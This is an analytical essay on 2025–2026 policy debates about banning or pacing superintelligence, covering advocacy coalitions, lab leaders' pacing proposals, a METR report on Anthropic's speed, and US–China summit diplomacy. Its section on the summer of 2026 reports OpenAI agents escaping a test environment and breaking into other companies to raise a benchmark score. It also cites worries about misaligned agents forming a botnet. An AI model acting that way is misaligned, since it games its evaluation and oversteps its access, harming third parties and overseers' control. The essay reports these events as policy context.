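These groups can concede that a unilateral halt would help China, because they are not proposing one. Their difficulty is getting Beijing to agree. Tristan Harris, a technology critic who signed the statement, cited as a precedent President Xi's personal request for an agreement with President Biden to keep AI out of nuclear command and control. He concluded that "when existential stakes are mutually recognized, agreement is possible". This is encouraging but a weak precedent, because neither government had to give up a profitable industry or admit inspectors. An AI treaty would require both, although inspectors could at least count the chips in data centers.

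The Future of Life Institute also argues that the United States should restrain its own companies because an AI that nobody controls would harm the country that built it. *Control Inversion*, a study by the institute's executive director, Anthony Aguirre, says in its subtitle that superintelligent agents "would absorb power, not grant it". The institute repeated its demand for early limits in September 2026, in response to a joint statement by heads of state. *We must pressure AI companies* (Brakel, 2026) called for immediate limits on recursive self-improvement and immediate pressure on the companies.

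This is a good reason not to build superintelligence first, but a weaker reason for the United States to stop alone, because an uncontrolled Chinese system could kill Americans just as easily as an American one. American limits would reduce the danger only if American companies are the most likely to reach superintelligence soon, or if China would slow down without American models to copy, both of which are plausible.

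Mark Beall signed the call to prohibit superintelligence four months after urging Congress to speed up American AI, warning that superintelligence without safeguards would be "power without moral restraint". These positions are compatible if the race is to develop better AI that people can still control, which the statement allows.

Americans for Responsible Innovation, a bipartisan group led by former congressman Brad Carson, advocates safety rules, including model testing, and keeping advanced chips out of China, rather than a halt. The China argument is weaker against this programme because a company can keep training while someone tests its latest model. The group can also argue that chip controls protect the American lead in the meantime.

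The Alliance for Secure AI works mainly on Republicans. Its founder, Brendan Steinhauser, helped build the Tea Party movement and ran Senator John Cornyn's campaign. In *Can Republicans STOP AI Doom?*, Shapira interviewed him and his wife, Randan, a political organizer. She said they often hear from Republicans that "if we don't do it, China's gonna do it". Brendan Steinhauser's reply was mostly political. He said that voters who support Trump want safeguards, and that no amount of technology money would change public opinion because people don't trust the companies. Shapira doubted that incremental laws and protests against data centers would work quickly enough, but the Steinhausers see them as a way to build the coalition that could eventually regulate superintelligence.

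However, a testing requirement could have the same effect as a ban. Testing means little unless the examiner can refuse permission, and Tegmark's agency would refuse any company that could not show its system was under control. If no company could show that, the result would be a freeze, and the argument about China would apply in full.

### Why religious and populist conservatives signed

According to Castanet, the Future of Life Institute recruited Bannon and Beck to appeal to Trump's Make America Great Again movement while Trump's staff were trying to reduce limits on AI. The appeal worked partly because many conservatives already disliked the technology for their own reasons. Johnnie Moore, an evangelical leader, called the creation of superintelligent machines unnecessary and "unacceptably dangerous and immoral." Walter Kim, another evangelical leader, and Paolo Benanti, who advises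 the Vatican on AI, also signed. In *Will Conservatives Constrain the Machines?*, published in The American Conservative, Nicastro (2026) described the need for a political response to AI as increasingly urgent.

A safety researcher who fears losing control of AI might welcome superintelligence once somebody had solved that problem. Moore, however, thinks building it is wrong, and workers who expect it to take their jobs could still object if it were safe. The condition about public support lets all of them sign the same statement, because it gives people who object on moral or economic grounds a say even after scientists are satisfied that superintelligence is safe.

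The coalition spelled out these other concerns in *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), released in March. The backers included the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, the American Federation of Teachers, the Institute for Family Studies and the Congress of Christian Leaders, alongside PauseAI and ControlAI. They agreed on 34 principles, including a ban on legal personhood for AI systems and criminal liability for executives whose products cause serious harm. The declaration also repeats the call for a halt to superintelligence, with the same two conditions, according to The News International's *2026 Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026). Tegmark now attacked a "race to replace" people and warned that superintelligence could take every human job.

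A longer list brings in more allies, but those allies could get much of what they want without any limit on frontier training. In March 2026 Florida's Republican governor, Ron DeSantis, told state agencies to work with the institute on harms from AI companion apps by training crisis counselors and creating a form for families to report problems. This may help parents, but it doesn't slow superintelligence. Labour's presence also somewhat supports Ball's prediction that people worried about their jobs would want a say in any safety agency. Whether that is a defect depends on what one thinks the agency is for.

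Bannon and the left also disagree about who should act. He and Senator Sanders both spoke at a Washington event on September 15, 2026, and attacked AI billionaires for moving too fast. Shepard and Birnbaum (2026), in *AI Fears pair Bernie with Bannon*, reported that Sanders wanted Congress to legislate while Bannon preferred executive action by Trump, because legislation would be "enormously complicated and take a while". Bannon is right that legislation would be slow, but Trump opposes slowing down AI, so executive action depends on changing the president's mind. A treaty would also be awkward for populists, because many Republican voters want the country to act alone.

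### The campaigns of 2026

Besides collecting names, the institute began an $8 million advertising campaign early in the year, "Protect What's Human", aimed at voters in Iowa, Kentucky, Maine, Michigan and North Carolina. In July, more than 1,200 employees of AI companies asked Washington to help prepare for a slowdown (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

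By autumn several campaigns were again asking for a slowdown, not just a ban on some future system. Team Human's petition *#TeamHuman*, led by popular online video creators, calls for "a global slowdown through international agreements". The Center for AI Safety planned to deliver the signatures to lawmakers in Washington and Brussels. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September, had given the campaigners a new warning from inside the industry, accusing Anthropic and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". Tegmark told CBS News, in *Humans are "close to being outsmarted" by superintelligence, AI expert says*, that in an unrestrained race the chance of losing control within a few decades was "way above 50%". That is his own judgment, and nobody has a reliable method for calculating such a number.

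The ban also began to look less remote. In late November, Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, wrote that "superintelligence is arriving", according to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*. A week earlier Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, had said he believed he had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous open problem in mathematics, with help from the company's Claude model, though nobody had verified the proof. But AI that helps to settle such problems is close to the kind Ball had feared a ban would catch, so the definition he asked for matters more than it did a year earlier. Mowshowitz's 2025 argument that a ban would cost the companies nothing for years is also harder to make.

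Representative Yassamin Ansari, an Arizona Democrat, responded to Wang by urging Congress to "pause advanced AI development with urgency, and ban artificial superintelligence". She wanted both the 2025 prohibition and something like the 2023 pause, and said neither could wait until 2027.

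## The AI companies: the September 2026 call to slow down

Max Tegmark did not expect the heads of the big AI developers to sign the 2025 call for a ban on superintelligence. Less than a year later, the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind spoke in favour of slowing down, though they promised much less than a freeze.

### What the companies wanted in 2025

In March 2025, OpenAI sent the White House a submission that used competition with China to argue for lighter rules. Anthropic talked about China just as much but asked for controls on chips. Amodei wrote that DeepSeek's releases had made export controls "even more existentially important than they were a week ago". In an interview that quoted this line, he told ChinaTalk that three to five American companies could make frontier or near-frontier models, and that one Chinese company had joined them.

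Each request suited the company that made it. Lighter rules would save OpenAI some money and time. Anthropic does not sell chips, so export controls do little harm to its business and hold back possible competitors. Big Technology's *The Making Of Dario Amodei* (2025) reports that Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip seller Nvidia, publicly rebuked Amodei for supporting the controls.

Anthropic did not treat China as a reason to avoid regulation at home. Amodei argued against a proposed ten-year moratorium on AI regulation, and in a statement on American AI leadership he responded to the claim that state laws would hand China the lead. He agreed that the lead mattered enormously but denied that modest rules would lose it. He wrote that the real risk was "filling the PRC's data centers with US chips they can't make themselves", not a state law covering only the largest companies.

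Anthropic kept to this position. Chhabra (2025), testifying to the Senate for the company in December, warned that Chinese leaders knew where they were behind and were mobilizing vast resources to catch up. In a 2026 paper with two scenarios for 2028, Anthropic urged the United States and its allies not to squander their advantage in computing power. Neither the testimony nor the paper proposed slowing American AI.

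### How the summer of 2026 changed the argument

On June 4, 2026, Anthropic published a report on recursive self-improvement, "When AI builds itself". The company was in a dispute with Washington that month, after the Commerce Department ordered it to stop foreign nationals from using its two newest models. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* suggested that the report mattered more than the dispute.

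Amodei also proposed a law on testing frontier models that month. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he compared politicians to Treebeard, the Tolkien character who needs a whole day to say hello. He wrote that in four years AI had gone from barely producing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies.

Research requires choosing what to try as well as writing code. Fist and Khan of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, described an Anthropic experiment in which AI models and two human researchers each had five to seven days to propose and test ideas on an open problem in AI safety. The models improved performance by 97% and the people by 23%. The gap is large, but the experiment covered only one problem and two people, and Anthropic has an interest in the result. Fist and Khan thought it was still unclear how much such automation speeds up AI progress overall.

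In July OpenAI lost control of some of its agents, AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves. They escaped a locked testing environment, reached the internet and broke into at least two companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, to get a higher score on a cybersecurity test, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Altman called it the first security breach he had felt "viscerally" and said it had forced OpenAI to pause its training. He later said on a podcast that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development" so that society had time to prepare.

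On July 28, employees of the frontier labs published the open letter "Pacing the Frontier". A few days later it had 1,324 signatures, according to Willison (2026), a software developer who blogs about AI. The signers included OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Ilya Sutskever of the start-up Safe Superintelligence. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools for pacing automated AI development. Nolan reported that they wanted the tools in case a slowdown ever became necessary. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

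Anthropic and OpenAI both posted messages of support, though OpenAI's was cautious. According to thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, OpenAI said the world would need to pace AI "at some point in the future" if acceleration became high enough. That statement does not commit the company to any change this year.

Fist and Khan complained that "pacing" was vague and offered their own version. The government would identify which kinds of automated AI research carried severe risks. It would encourage companies to move staff and chips from that research to safety work, to defences against cyberattacks and engineered viruses, and to practical uses of existing AI. The public might get useful AI sooner under this plan. But Fist and Khan also wanted to extend the American lead, and one reader objected that this could require the research they hoped to restrain. Chip controls would avoid some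 of that conflict because they would extend the lead by slowing China.

Pressure for an agreement between the labs was also growing from outside. On September 4, a statement on the website of the New York State Assembly (2026) called on all frontier labs to negotiate a "Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework" that third parties could verify. Its signers wanted the framework because they thought AI was likely to move faster than legislation, but they did not mean it to replace laws.

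### What Amodei proposed on September 12

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, went further than the employees and said the slowdown was needed now. He gave two reasons. First, AI had been advancing drastically faster since about that summer, mainly because AI was helping to build the next generation. Second, he had seen from the Hugging Face break-in what a group of misaligned agents (ones pursuing goals their developers did not intend) might do with greater abilities. He worried that within 6 to 12 months such a group could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

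He had not supported the Future of Life Institute's 2023 call for a pause. He wrote that the models of that time were too weak to deceive or cheat in any serious way, so using them to study alignment was like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models misbehave in ways researchers can examine. He thought an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger if companies spent it on alignment. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* listed other uses he proposed for the time, including more testing and interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model.

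Under Amodei's version of pacing, companies would take enough time to make each model safe, and outsiders would confirm that they had. He proposed three steps, which need not happen strictly in order:

1. **Embedded evaluators.** Each frontier company gives a team of outsiders continuing access similar to an employee's. The team checks whether the company keeps its safety commitments, reports incidents and examines how the company trains its models as well as the finished products.
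2. **Democratic coordination.** Frontier companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. **Global coordination.** Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Competitors who agree to hold back their products may break antitrust law, so the second step would need a government waiver. For the third, *Who gets to set AI's speed?* in The New Indian Express reports that Amodei described four levels of agreement with China, from a ban on AI-assisted bioweapons up to a full pause. He therefore did not rule out a mutual freeze, but he put it at the end of a long process.

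The first step was the only one Anthropic committed to take without waiting for others, and it asked governments to require the same of its competitors. Embedded evaluators could reveal that a company was cutting corners, which might embarrass it into slowing down. As Amodei described it, their job was to verify, report and help assess, and did not include the power to stop a training run.

### Slowing down and widening the lead

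Amodei paired the slowdown with measures against China. He warned of "grave danger" to the United States and other countries if China took the lead (KPBS, *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development*, 2026). He asked Washington not to sell China powerful chips or chipmaking equipment, and to crack down on smuggling and on remote access to data centers abroad (Stan, *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*, 2026). He also wanted companies to guard better against the theft and unauthorized distillation of their models. He believed these steps together would "widen America's lead significantly over the next 3-5 years" (Sputnik, *Anthropic CEO’s China AI Curbs Draw Criticism as ‘Hostile’ and ‘Groundless’*, 2026).

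Mark Beall similarly told Congress in 2025 that Washington can protect its lead by slowing China down. Amodei acknowledged that the size of the American lead limits how much democratic countries can slow down, according to *AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026). He accepts most of the China argument, then, but thinks the United States can slow somewhat without losing its lead.

The plan is coherent as long as Washington uses the extra lead as time for safety work. The third step is difficult because Amodei needs the agreement of China, the country he wants to hold back. Guo Jiakun, a spokesman for China's foreign ministry, accused him of "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition". KPBS reported a more useful explanation of Beijing's difficulty from Lizzi C. Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute, who asked what cooperation on safety would consist of if the United States was also restricting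 China's access to advanced computing.

The New Indian Express's column tried to make this problem precise with a KU Leuven and Future of Life Institute model of a two-player race. KU Leuven is a Belgian university. The model's four variables are the capability gap between the players, the size of the winner's advantage, the harm from losing control of AI, and uncertainty about whether there is a prize at all. Depending on their values, both players pause, both race, both would prefer to pause but fear betrayal, or the leader pauses while the other sprints to catch up. The columnist thought Amodei was describing the last case. In the model, that situation ends when the player behind becomes more afraid of a catastrophe, not when it has fewer chips. Yet Amodei spent three paragraphs on chips and one sentence on sharing incident data with Beijing.

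That is a fair criticism of how he divided his attention. But chip controls could still delay China without changing any minds there, and delay is what Amodei wants from them. The column's other objection is harder to answer. Amodei compared a "speed limit" on recursive self-improvement to the SALT agreements, in which Washington and Moscow capped their missile numbers. Satellites could count missiles, but a data center where an AI is training its successor looks the same from outside as one where an AI is answering users' questions. Embedded evaluators working inside the companies would solve this, but China would have to let them in.

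Others questioned whether a Chinese lead would be as dangerous as Amodei claims. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agreed that the United States could not simply stop while China continued. But he asked which capabilities counted as leading, how a small advantage in models would become military domination, and why manufacturing, energy and alliances would stop mattering. He also asked why, if AI became powerful enough to outweigh these, anyone should assume the United States would still control it. Amodei has a partial answer, since he wants the extra time in order to keep control, but that doesn't establish how large a lead is worth having.

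### Who agreed, and who promised anything

The other leaders replied quickly. Altman said, "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier," and added that OpenAI had been discussing the subject for weeks. He promised that OpenAI would also give independent evaluators the kind of access employees have. Musk, who leads xAI, wrote "Dario is right" but named no policy, according to Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started*. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also expressed support.

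Three leaders agreed with what Amodei said, but only Altman matched his commitment. Musk's three-word statement of support did not commit his company to changing how it would spend the $20 billion it had raised to speed up its AI development and infrastructure. Hassabis had said in May that all the leading labs were "quite focused" on AI that improves itself. That makes his support for pacing more interesting, but he did not offer a plan.

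OpenAI did pause training in July, but because its agents had attacked other companies. Pausing to deal with a security failure does not necessarily mean accepting a slower pace. In 2025, according to Fist and Khan, Altman set March 2028 as the target for a "true automated researcher". He has warned that people might lose control of AI and that one person or company might gain too much power from it. A system that does AI research by itself could make both more likely, so OpenAI would have to explain how pacing affects the 2028 target.

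Anthropic's conduct deserves the same suspicion. Its evaluators might slow it down by finding problems, but in September the company did not promise to train less or to release models later. Its training delay came around November 30, when Amodei's second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), appeared.

### Would the rules protect the companies that asked for them?

Regulatory capture happens when an industry gains control of the rules that are supposed to restrain it. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's AI czar, accused Anthropic's Jack Clark of running a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". In *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, Albergotti (2025) disagreed. After years of reporting on companies' self-serving claims, he judged that Clark and Amodei were not faking their fears.

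In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) believed that Amodei meant what he wrote but found that every proposal would benefit Anthropic. The company already does much of the testing it wants the government to require of its competitors. Limits on distillation would make it harder for other developers, including the Chinese companies that often charge less, to learn from Anthropic's models.

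The same suspicion arose over open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Anthropic did not sign a public statement supporting them in July and published its own position three days later. According to Willison, it said it had "never advocated for a ban" on such models but wanted a crackdown on industrial-scale distillation. A crackdown has a real security justification, because a copied model may lack the original's safeguards, but it would also protect Anthropic's sales.

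Amodei answered the charge in his statement on American AI leadership. He said that Anthropic depends on start-ups and has tens of thousands of them as customers, so damaging them would make no sense. He added that Anthropic had given up significant revenue by refusing to serve companies under Chinese control. These are good answers to the claim that Anthropic wants to crush small firms, particularly as he defended a state law that covers only the largest developers.

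They don't deal with the second step of his plan. If the leading companies agreed on a maximum rate of progress that applied to everyone, a company behind them would struggle to catch up. Alberto thinks Anthropic and OpenAI already dominate the frontier and that others will have difficulty reaching them. An antitrust waiver could make their dominance permanent unless the agreement let smaller developers advance freely until they caught up. Safety might justify such an arrangement, but the government should write the terms, because the companies have too much to gain from them.

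Karpf was also sceptical of embedded evaluators. Amodei cited bank supervisors as a precedent, but banks admit supervisors because the law requires it and regulators can impose heavy fines. Karpf said Anthropic advertised entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year, and that an evaluator with the same skills, working in the same office for a fifth of the pay, would eventually apply for one. He compared the likely result to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited Enron before Enron collapsed.

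Karpf doubted in particular that METR, the nonprofit Amodei gave as an example, could do the job. He quoted another writer, SE Gyges, who considered METR understaffed and not really independent, since Anthropic could withdraw any authority it had. Karpf was less fair in saying that Amodei wants the industry to regulate itself, because Amodei asked for mandatory evaluators and described voluntary standards as something to pursue "in parallel with the regulatory route". But until a law exists, Karpf's objection applies to both Anthropic and OpenAI, since either can end the arrangement.

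Critics also say that frightening people about AI helps to sell it. Liu Shaoshan, a Shenzhen researcher who once worked with Amodei, told the Global Times that technology companies have strong incentives to make AI seem more powerful and dangerous than it is. The Global Times is a Chinese state newspaper and had its own reasons to print this, but the incentive exists. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, and Karpf noted that it was boasting of a potential market worth $30 trillion. Investors who read that Anthropic's technology may soon build its own successor might well want to buy shares.

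Karpf concluded that Amodei was "not worried enough to delay going public". That shows that commerce matters to Amodei, as he admits, but not that the danger is exaggerated. The July break-in happened at OpenAI, and the other victims had no reason to advertise Anthropic's products. Anthropic has also reported similar, less serious incidents of its own.

### The November report on Anthropic's speed

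On November 5, METR published evidence that Anthropic had been speeding up its AI development. The company had invited the nonprofit to interview its staff and study its internal data, and METR studied the data from mid-August to late October. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at "well specified tasks" about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to Chan and Huamani in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*.

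METR also compared scores on benchmarks, which are standard tests of what models can do. Anthropic appeared to have made as much progress in the past year as in the two years from October 2023 to October 2025, which would mean its average speed had doubled. But if it was already accelerating during those two years, its speed in 2025 was above the two-year average, and the increase since then would be less than double on this measure.

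The researchers said they could "confidently" rule out growth in the computing power used for training as the cause. Their best guess was that Anthropic's own AI was speeding up the company's research, as Amodei had claimed in September. They were less sure about the size of the effect. The improvement might be limited to tasks that a computer can grade and not extend to the messier work people do. Anthropic might also have understated its earlier progress, which would make the recent figure look larger. METR's own team disagreed on some points.

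Fist and Khan noted that an independent index of AI capabilities from the research group Epoch AI showed no recent speedup as of August 2026. This is compatible with METR's result, because METR looked at unreleased models and at one company, and because labs start using models weeks or months before releasing them. But the case for a doubling therefore depends largely on data that outsiders cannot inspect.

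Anthropic made that harder by redacting parts of the report. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder who leads much of the company's safety work, said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. He said the redacted details were commercially sensitive and would give others "a roadmap" for going faster, but accepted that removing them made METR's work harder to check, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). Both reasons are plausible, but any company could cite commercial sensitivity to justify withholding information.

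METR takes no payment for its work and is funded by donations, but it depends to some extent on AI companies, which give it free access to their models. Still, it published a conclusion that was awkward for Anthropic weeks before the company's planned share sale, which is modest evidence against the view that METR cannot act as a check. McCandlish said the study had begun well before the September commitment and was separate from it, but that it showed why evaluators were a good idea.

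Critics could reasonably call it hypocritical for a company to double its speed and then ask everyone to slow down. But most of the year that METR measured came before September 12, which weakens the accusation, because a company can realize it is going too fast and say so. A similar result for the year after the essay would count against Anthropic. METR's study of internal data covered only Anthropic, so it cannot show whether OpenAI sped up by more or less, and the fact that outsiders have seen less of OpenAI is not evidence that it was more restrained.

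Some safety advocates have a more basic objection to Anthropic than its speed. Liron Shapira said that by building AI while warning about it, Anthropic makes it seem acceptable for anybody to build it. Anthropic defends itself with the idea of a "race to the top", in which it shows that careful methods can succeed commercially and competitors copy them. Amodei says that when recruits tell other companies they chose Anthropic for some responsible practice, those companies become much more interested in that practice. thezvi answered in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that competitors also copy the race to superintelligence, and that Anthropic could set a good example from second or joint first place.

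### Why a company says it cannot slow down alone

Axios described the labs' problem as a prisoner's dilemma. In a simple version, two labs can each slow down or race, and we can score the outcomes for each lab from 1 (worst) to 4 (best). If one races while the other slows, the racer gets 4 and the other gets 1. Each gets 3 if both slow and 2 if both race. Racing earns a lab one point more whatever the other does, so both race and get 2 instead of 3.

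The scores are only an illustration, but they help show what each of Amodei's steps could do. An antitrust waiver would let the labs make a deal, and evaluators would let each lab see whether the other was keeping it. Neither step would change the scores, so each lab would still gain by breaking the deal if it could do so unnoticed or survive the consequences. A law that took two points from any lab that raced would change the scores, and each lab would then do better to slow down whatever the other did. If the other lab slowed, slowing would score 3 and racing 2. If the other lab raced, slowing would score 1 and racing 0.

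Real companies can also choose something between racing and stopping. OpenAI paused training in July and remained one of the two leaders. A lab that delays a model for a few weeks might lose some customers without losing the race. The dilemma therefore better explains why no company would stop for years on its own than why none would accept a short delay.

The companies' reason for not slowing down alone is the China argument applied to companies instead of countries. The difference is that a US law could make Anthropic, OpenAI and other American companies slow down together, but it could not penalize DeepSeek. Two days after Amodei's essay, President Trump called the efforts to get the US government involved part of a "SICK conspiracy".

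## The White House and the proposal for a mutual pause at the Trump–Xi summit

An American law cannot punish DeepSeek for racing to develop AI, so stopping labs in both countries would take an agreement with Beijing. President Trump had a chance to seek one on September 24, 2026, when he was due to meet President Xi Jinping in the United States. The day before, seventeen Democratic senators asked him to negotiate with Xi on AI safety and consider a mutual pause. Trump had already told the United Nations that he would not hold AI back.

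### What the Democrats asked for

Senator Chris Van Hollen of Maryland led the letter, and his 16 co-signers included Maria Cantwell, Elizabeth Warren and Tammy Duckworth. According to IANS's *US senators seek AI safety pact with China* (2026), they wanted a formal agreement on how advanced models are developed, tested and used, and they wanted Trump to raise the subject directly with Xi instead of leaving it to lower-level talks. Cantwell's office published parts of the text in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell & Colleagues Push Trump To Negotiate AI Guardrails With Xi Jinping*. The senators wanted the talks to cover standards for development and testing, the monitoring of models, human control over autonomous systems and "technological verification of any agreed upon terms".

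The senators firmly requested a negotiation about standards and, more tentatively, offered a mutual freeze as an option within it. In Enikos' *Politico* (2026), a Greek account of the Politico story that broke the news, they ask Trump to pursue a mutual slowdown or even a temporary pause in developing the most advanced systems. IANS reported that they wanted Trump to consider a pause as one way to keep AI from being used for cyberattacks and biological weapons.

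This let each signer stress a different part. The headline and opening sentence of Cantwell's release mention guardrails and global standards but not a pause, while the Greek headline had a freeze "on the table". A senator worried about appearing to give up the American lead can describe the letter as a request for testing rules. That probably made the letter easier to sign, but it also makes seventeen signatures weak evidence of seventeen votes for a freeze.

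The senators pointed out that the United States and the Soviet Union had reached nuclear agreements with ways to check compliance despite their differences, and they wanted a similar commitment to detailed technical work on AI. Those agreements show that rivals who distrust each other can make a deal, but training runs are harder to count than missiles.

To keep the talks from becoming an excuse for inaction at home, the senators also wrote that Congress and the companies should keep working on domestic safeguards in the meantime. They considered the existing safeguards in both countries insufficient. The United States had a voluntary testing scheme, and China reportedly required testing and registration for some AI applications, though the senators were unsure how consistently it applied those rules. China's rules somewhat weaken the warning from some American politicians that regulation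 would hand victory to an unregulated China. But requiring a company to register a chatbot is very different from requiring it to stop training, so the rules are no evidence that Beijing would accept a pause.

On September 18, a group of House Democrats that included Sara Jacobs and Ami Bera of California had called for sustained dialogue with China about AI safety risks, a milder request than Van Hollen's. Senator Sanders, an independent who sides with the Democrats, went further than Van Hollen, seeking a treaty to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence. In Hindustan Times' *'Hit brakes, ban superintelligence': US Senator warns Trump, Xi on AI race*, he called the AI executives' support for pacing a start but said that somebody racing towards a cliff should hit the brakes, not just ease off the gas. Meanwhile, Senate Democratic leader Chuck Schumer was pressing Trump to restrict China's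 access to American chips.

The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, gave a more practical reason to bring up pacing at the September meeting. It argued that key groups might not engage with the idea until Washington or Beijing called it a priority, or at least a possibility. By this reasoning, Trump could have helped by raising the subject even if Xi had said no.

### Trump's reasons for refusing

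Trump had made up his mind before the senators wrote. On September 14 he posted that the only guardrail the country needed was a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT" (Forlini, 2026, *Trump, Xi are unlikely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting*). He also phoned Nvidia's Jensen Huang while Huang was speaking on stage. Huang put him on speaker, and Trump told the crowd that whatever Amodei had said that weekend "won't stop our progress".

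Trump gave fuller reasons to the UN General Assembly on September 22. Earlier that day António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, had asked the countries leading in AI to share information about emerging safety risks and had proposed a multilateral framework for managing them. According to *Trump rejects calls for int'l regulation on AI* (2026), from China's state news agency Xinhua, Trump said the United States totally rejected any attempt to "construct a globalist scheme" to control AI. He also compared AI safety advocates' warnings to warnings about climate change, according to The New Indian Express' *Trump renames artificial intelligence as 'super intelligence', rejects international regulation of AI* (2026).

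Trump's objection to a globalist scheme applies to a UN body, but much less to a deal between two presidents, which is what Van Hollen had asked for. His other reasons apply to both. RedState's *Trump* (2026), a conservative commentary that quoted the speech at length, reports that he said "whoever wins super intelligence, wins", that the United States was leading China "by a lot", and that he would not stifle the growth of something bigger than the Industrial Revolution. A few days later he said the country was "not going to be putting on brakes", according to CBS News.

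Trump also announced that American government documents would now call the technology "super intelligence", because "artificial" made it sound fake. RedState doubted that the name would stick. If it does, voters who use the word for ordinary chatbots may think that safety advocates who want to prohibit superintelligence want to ban chatbots as well.

It is odd to say both that the United States is far ahead and that it cannot risk slowing down. Trump's claim about the lead supports the senators' proposal better than it supports his refusal. A long lead makes a mutual pause safer for the United States, since China would have to cheat for longer to overtake it. Suppose, for illustration, that American labs are nine months ahead. If they stopped alone for six months while Chinese labs continued at their old speed, the lead would shrink to three months. If both countries stopped for six months,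 it would stay at nine. If China cheated for two months of that pause before anyone noticed, it would fall to seven.

His remark about growth is a better reason to refuse. Even if China kept its word, a mutual pause would delay whatever AI can do for medicine or the economy, and someone who expects another Industrial Revolution will consider that a serious loss. But this argument depends on how AI's benefits compare with its dangers, not on China. Trump would have to defend it to a public that mostly thinks AI is moving too fast.

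The size of the lead is also uncertain. RedState supported Trump's claim with a count of data centers, 376 in China and between 4,767 and 5,427 in the United States. But the Chinese figure covers only centers that support AI, while the American one appears to cover data centers of all kinds, and neither accounts for the centers' size or chips.

Trump promised to be careful. He said the Justice Department would watch AI closely and that he had already used the department on this subject "very powerfully", though he didn't explain how. He said that law enforcement would "rein things in if we have to", then almost immediately said that the government would encourage AI and "not rein it in". Prosecutors can act against a company that has broken a law, but no federal law limits how capable a model may be, so they have no grounds to stop a training run just because it looks dangerous.

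### Could the two countries agree on a pause?

The Chinese government was no keener on a pause than Trump. Guo Jiakun, the foreign ministry spokesman who had accused Amodei of fearmongering, also said that such talk would "only hamper efforts toward sound global AI governance". George Chen of The Asia Group, a consulting firm, told Forlini that Xi sees AI as a once-in-a-lifetime chance to change the technological balance of power, is unhappy about American attempts to contain China, and will set his own pace. Boris Babic, a professor at the University of Hong Kong, dismissed Amodei's essay as "self-serving editorializing". He thought the gap between Chinese and American models was shrinking and that the Americans wanted a slowdown to preserve their lead.

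Babic's complaint points to the main difficulty in negotiating a mutual pause, which is that the country in front stays in front. This should make the idea attractive in Washington, but it gives Beijing a reason to refuse, especially if it believes it is catching up. The United States might have to offer something in return, most obviously access to chips. Many of the Americans who want a slowdown, including Amodei, would refuse to offer that.

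A pause could still benefit China in one respect. Senator Steve Daines, a Montana Republican, said after the summit that the United States was ahead in the capabilities of advanced models but behind China in adopting AI, according to IANS's *Trump-Xi summit triggers US Senate clash*. A pause on training new models would let Chinese factories and hospitals keep installing existing ones. If Daines is right, China could extend its lead in adoption during a pause, and American hawks could oppose one for that reason.

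Paul Triolo of the advisory firm DGA was more hopeful about Xi's aims, telling Forlini that Xi was interested in a "serious dialogue on frontier AI model safety". But he thought an agreement was a long way off, because the two countries had not settled basic questions such as what role government should play, how to run tests, and which models to test. Without an agreed test, neither side could say which systems a pause would cover. Chen thought the two governments might agree on principles to stop criminals and terrorists from using AI against financial systems or critical infrastructure, since neither wants such attacks.

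Altman tried flattery, telling Fortune that Trump and Xi could win the Nobel Peace Prize for a deal on AI safety. The prospect of a prize might appeal to Trump, but it would not answer Triolo's questions.

As an alternative to negotiation, Brookings proposed an ongoing dialogue in which each government would explain how it identifies, assesses and reduces a particular risk that both recognize. The governments might also promise to contact each other between meetings about anything urgent. Neither would have to give anything up, so the talks could begin at once. Brookings also noted that the 2024 statement by President Biden and Xi on human control of nuclear weapons, which treaty advocates often cite as a precedent, was not a formal agreement.

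Several Chinese scholars had similar ideas in May, according to the newsletter aisafetychina. Their proposals included talks about terminology, a way to communicate about incidents, and exercises in which officials would rehearse AI emergencies. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University wanted to turn the nuclear statement into detailed controls and extend it to other nuclear powers, but he thought a total ban on AI in nuclear command systems was unrealistic. The scholars do not speak for Beijing, but their proposals suggest that the two sides could agree on handling accidents well before they agreed on slowing down.

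### What the summit produced

American and Chinese officials discussed military uses of AI in Geneva in May 2024, but the governments did not resume the talks over the next two years, according to Tech Policy Press. Experts from Brookings and Tsinghua continued the unofficial meetings they had held since 2019.

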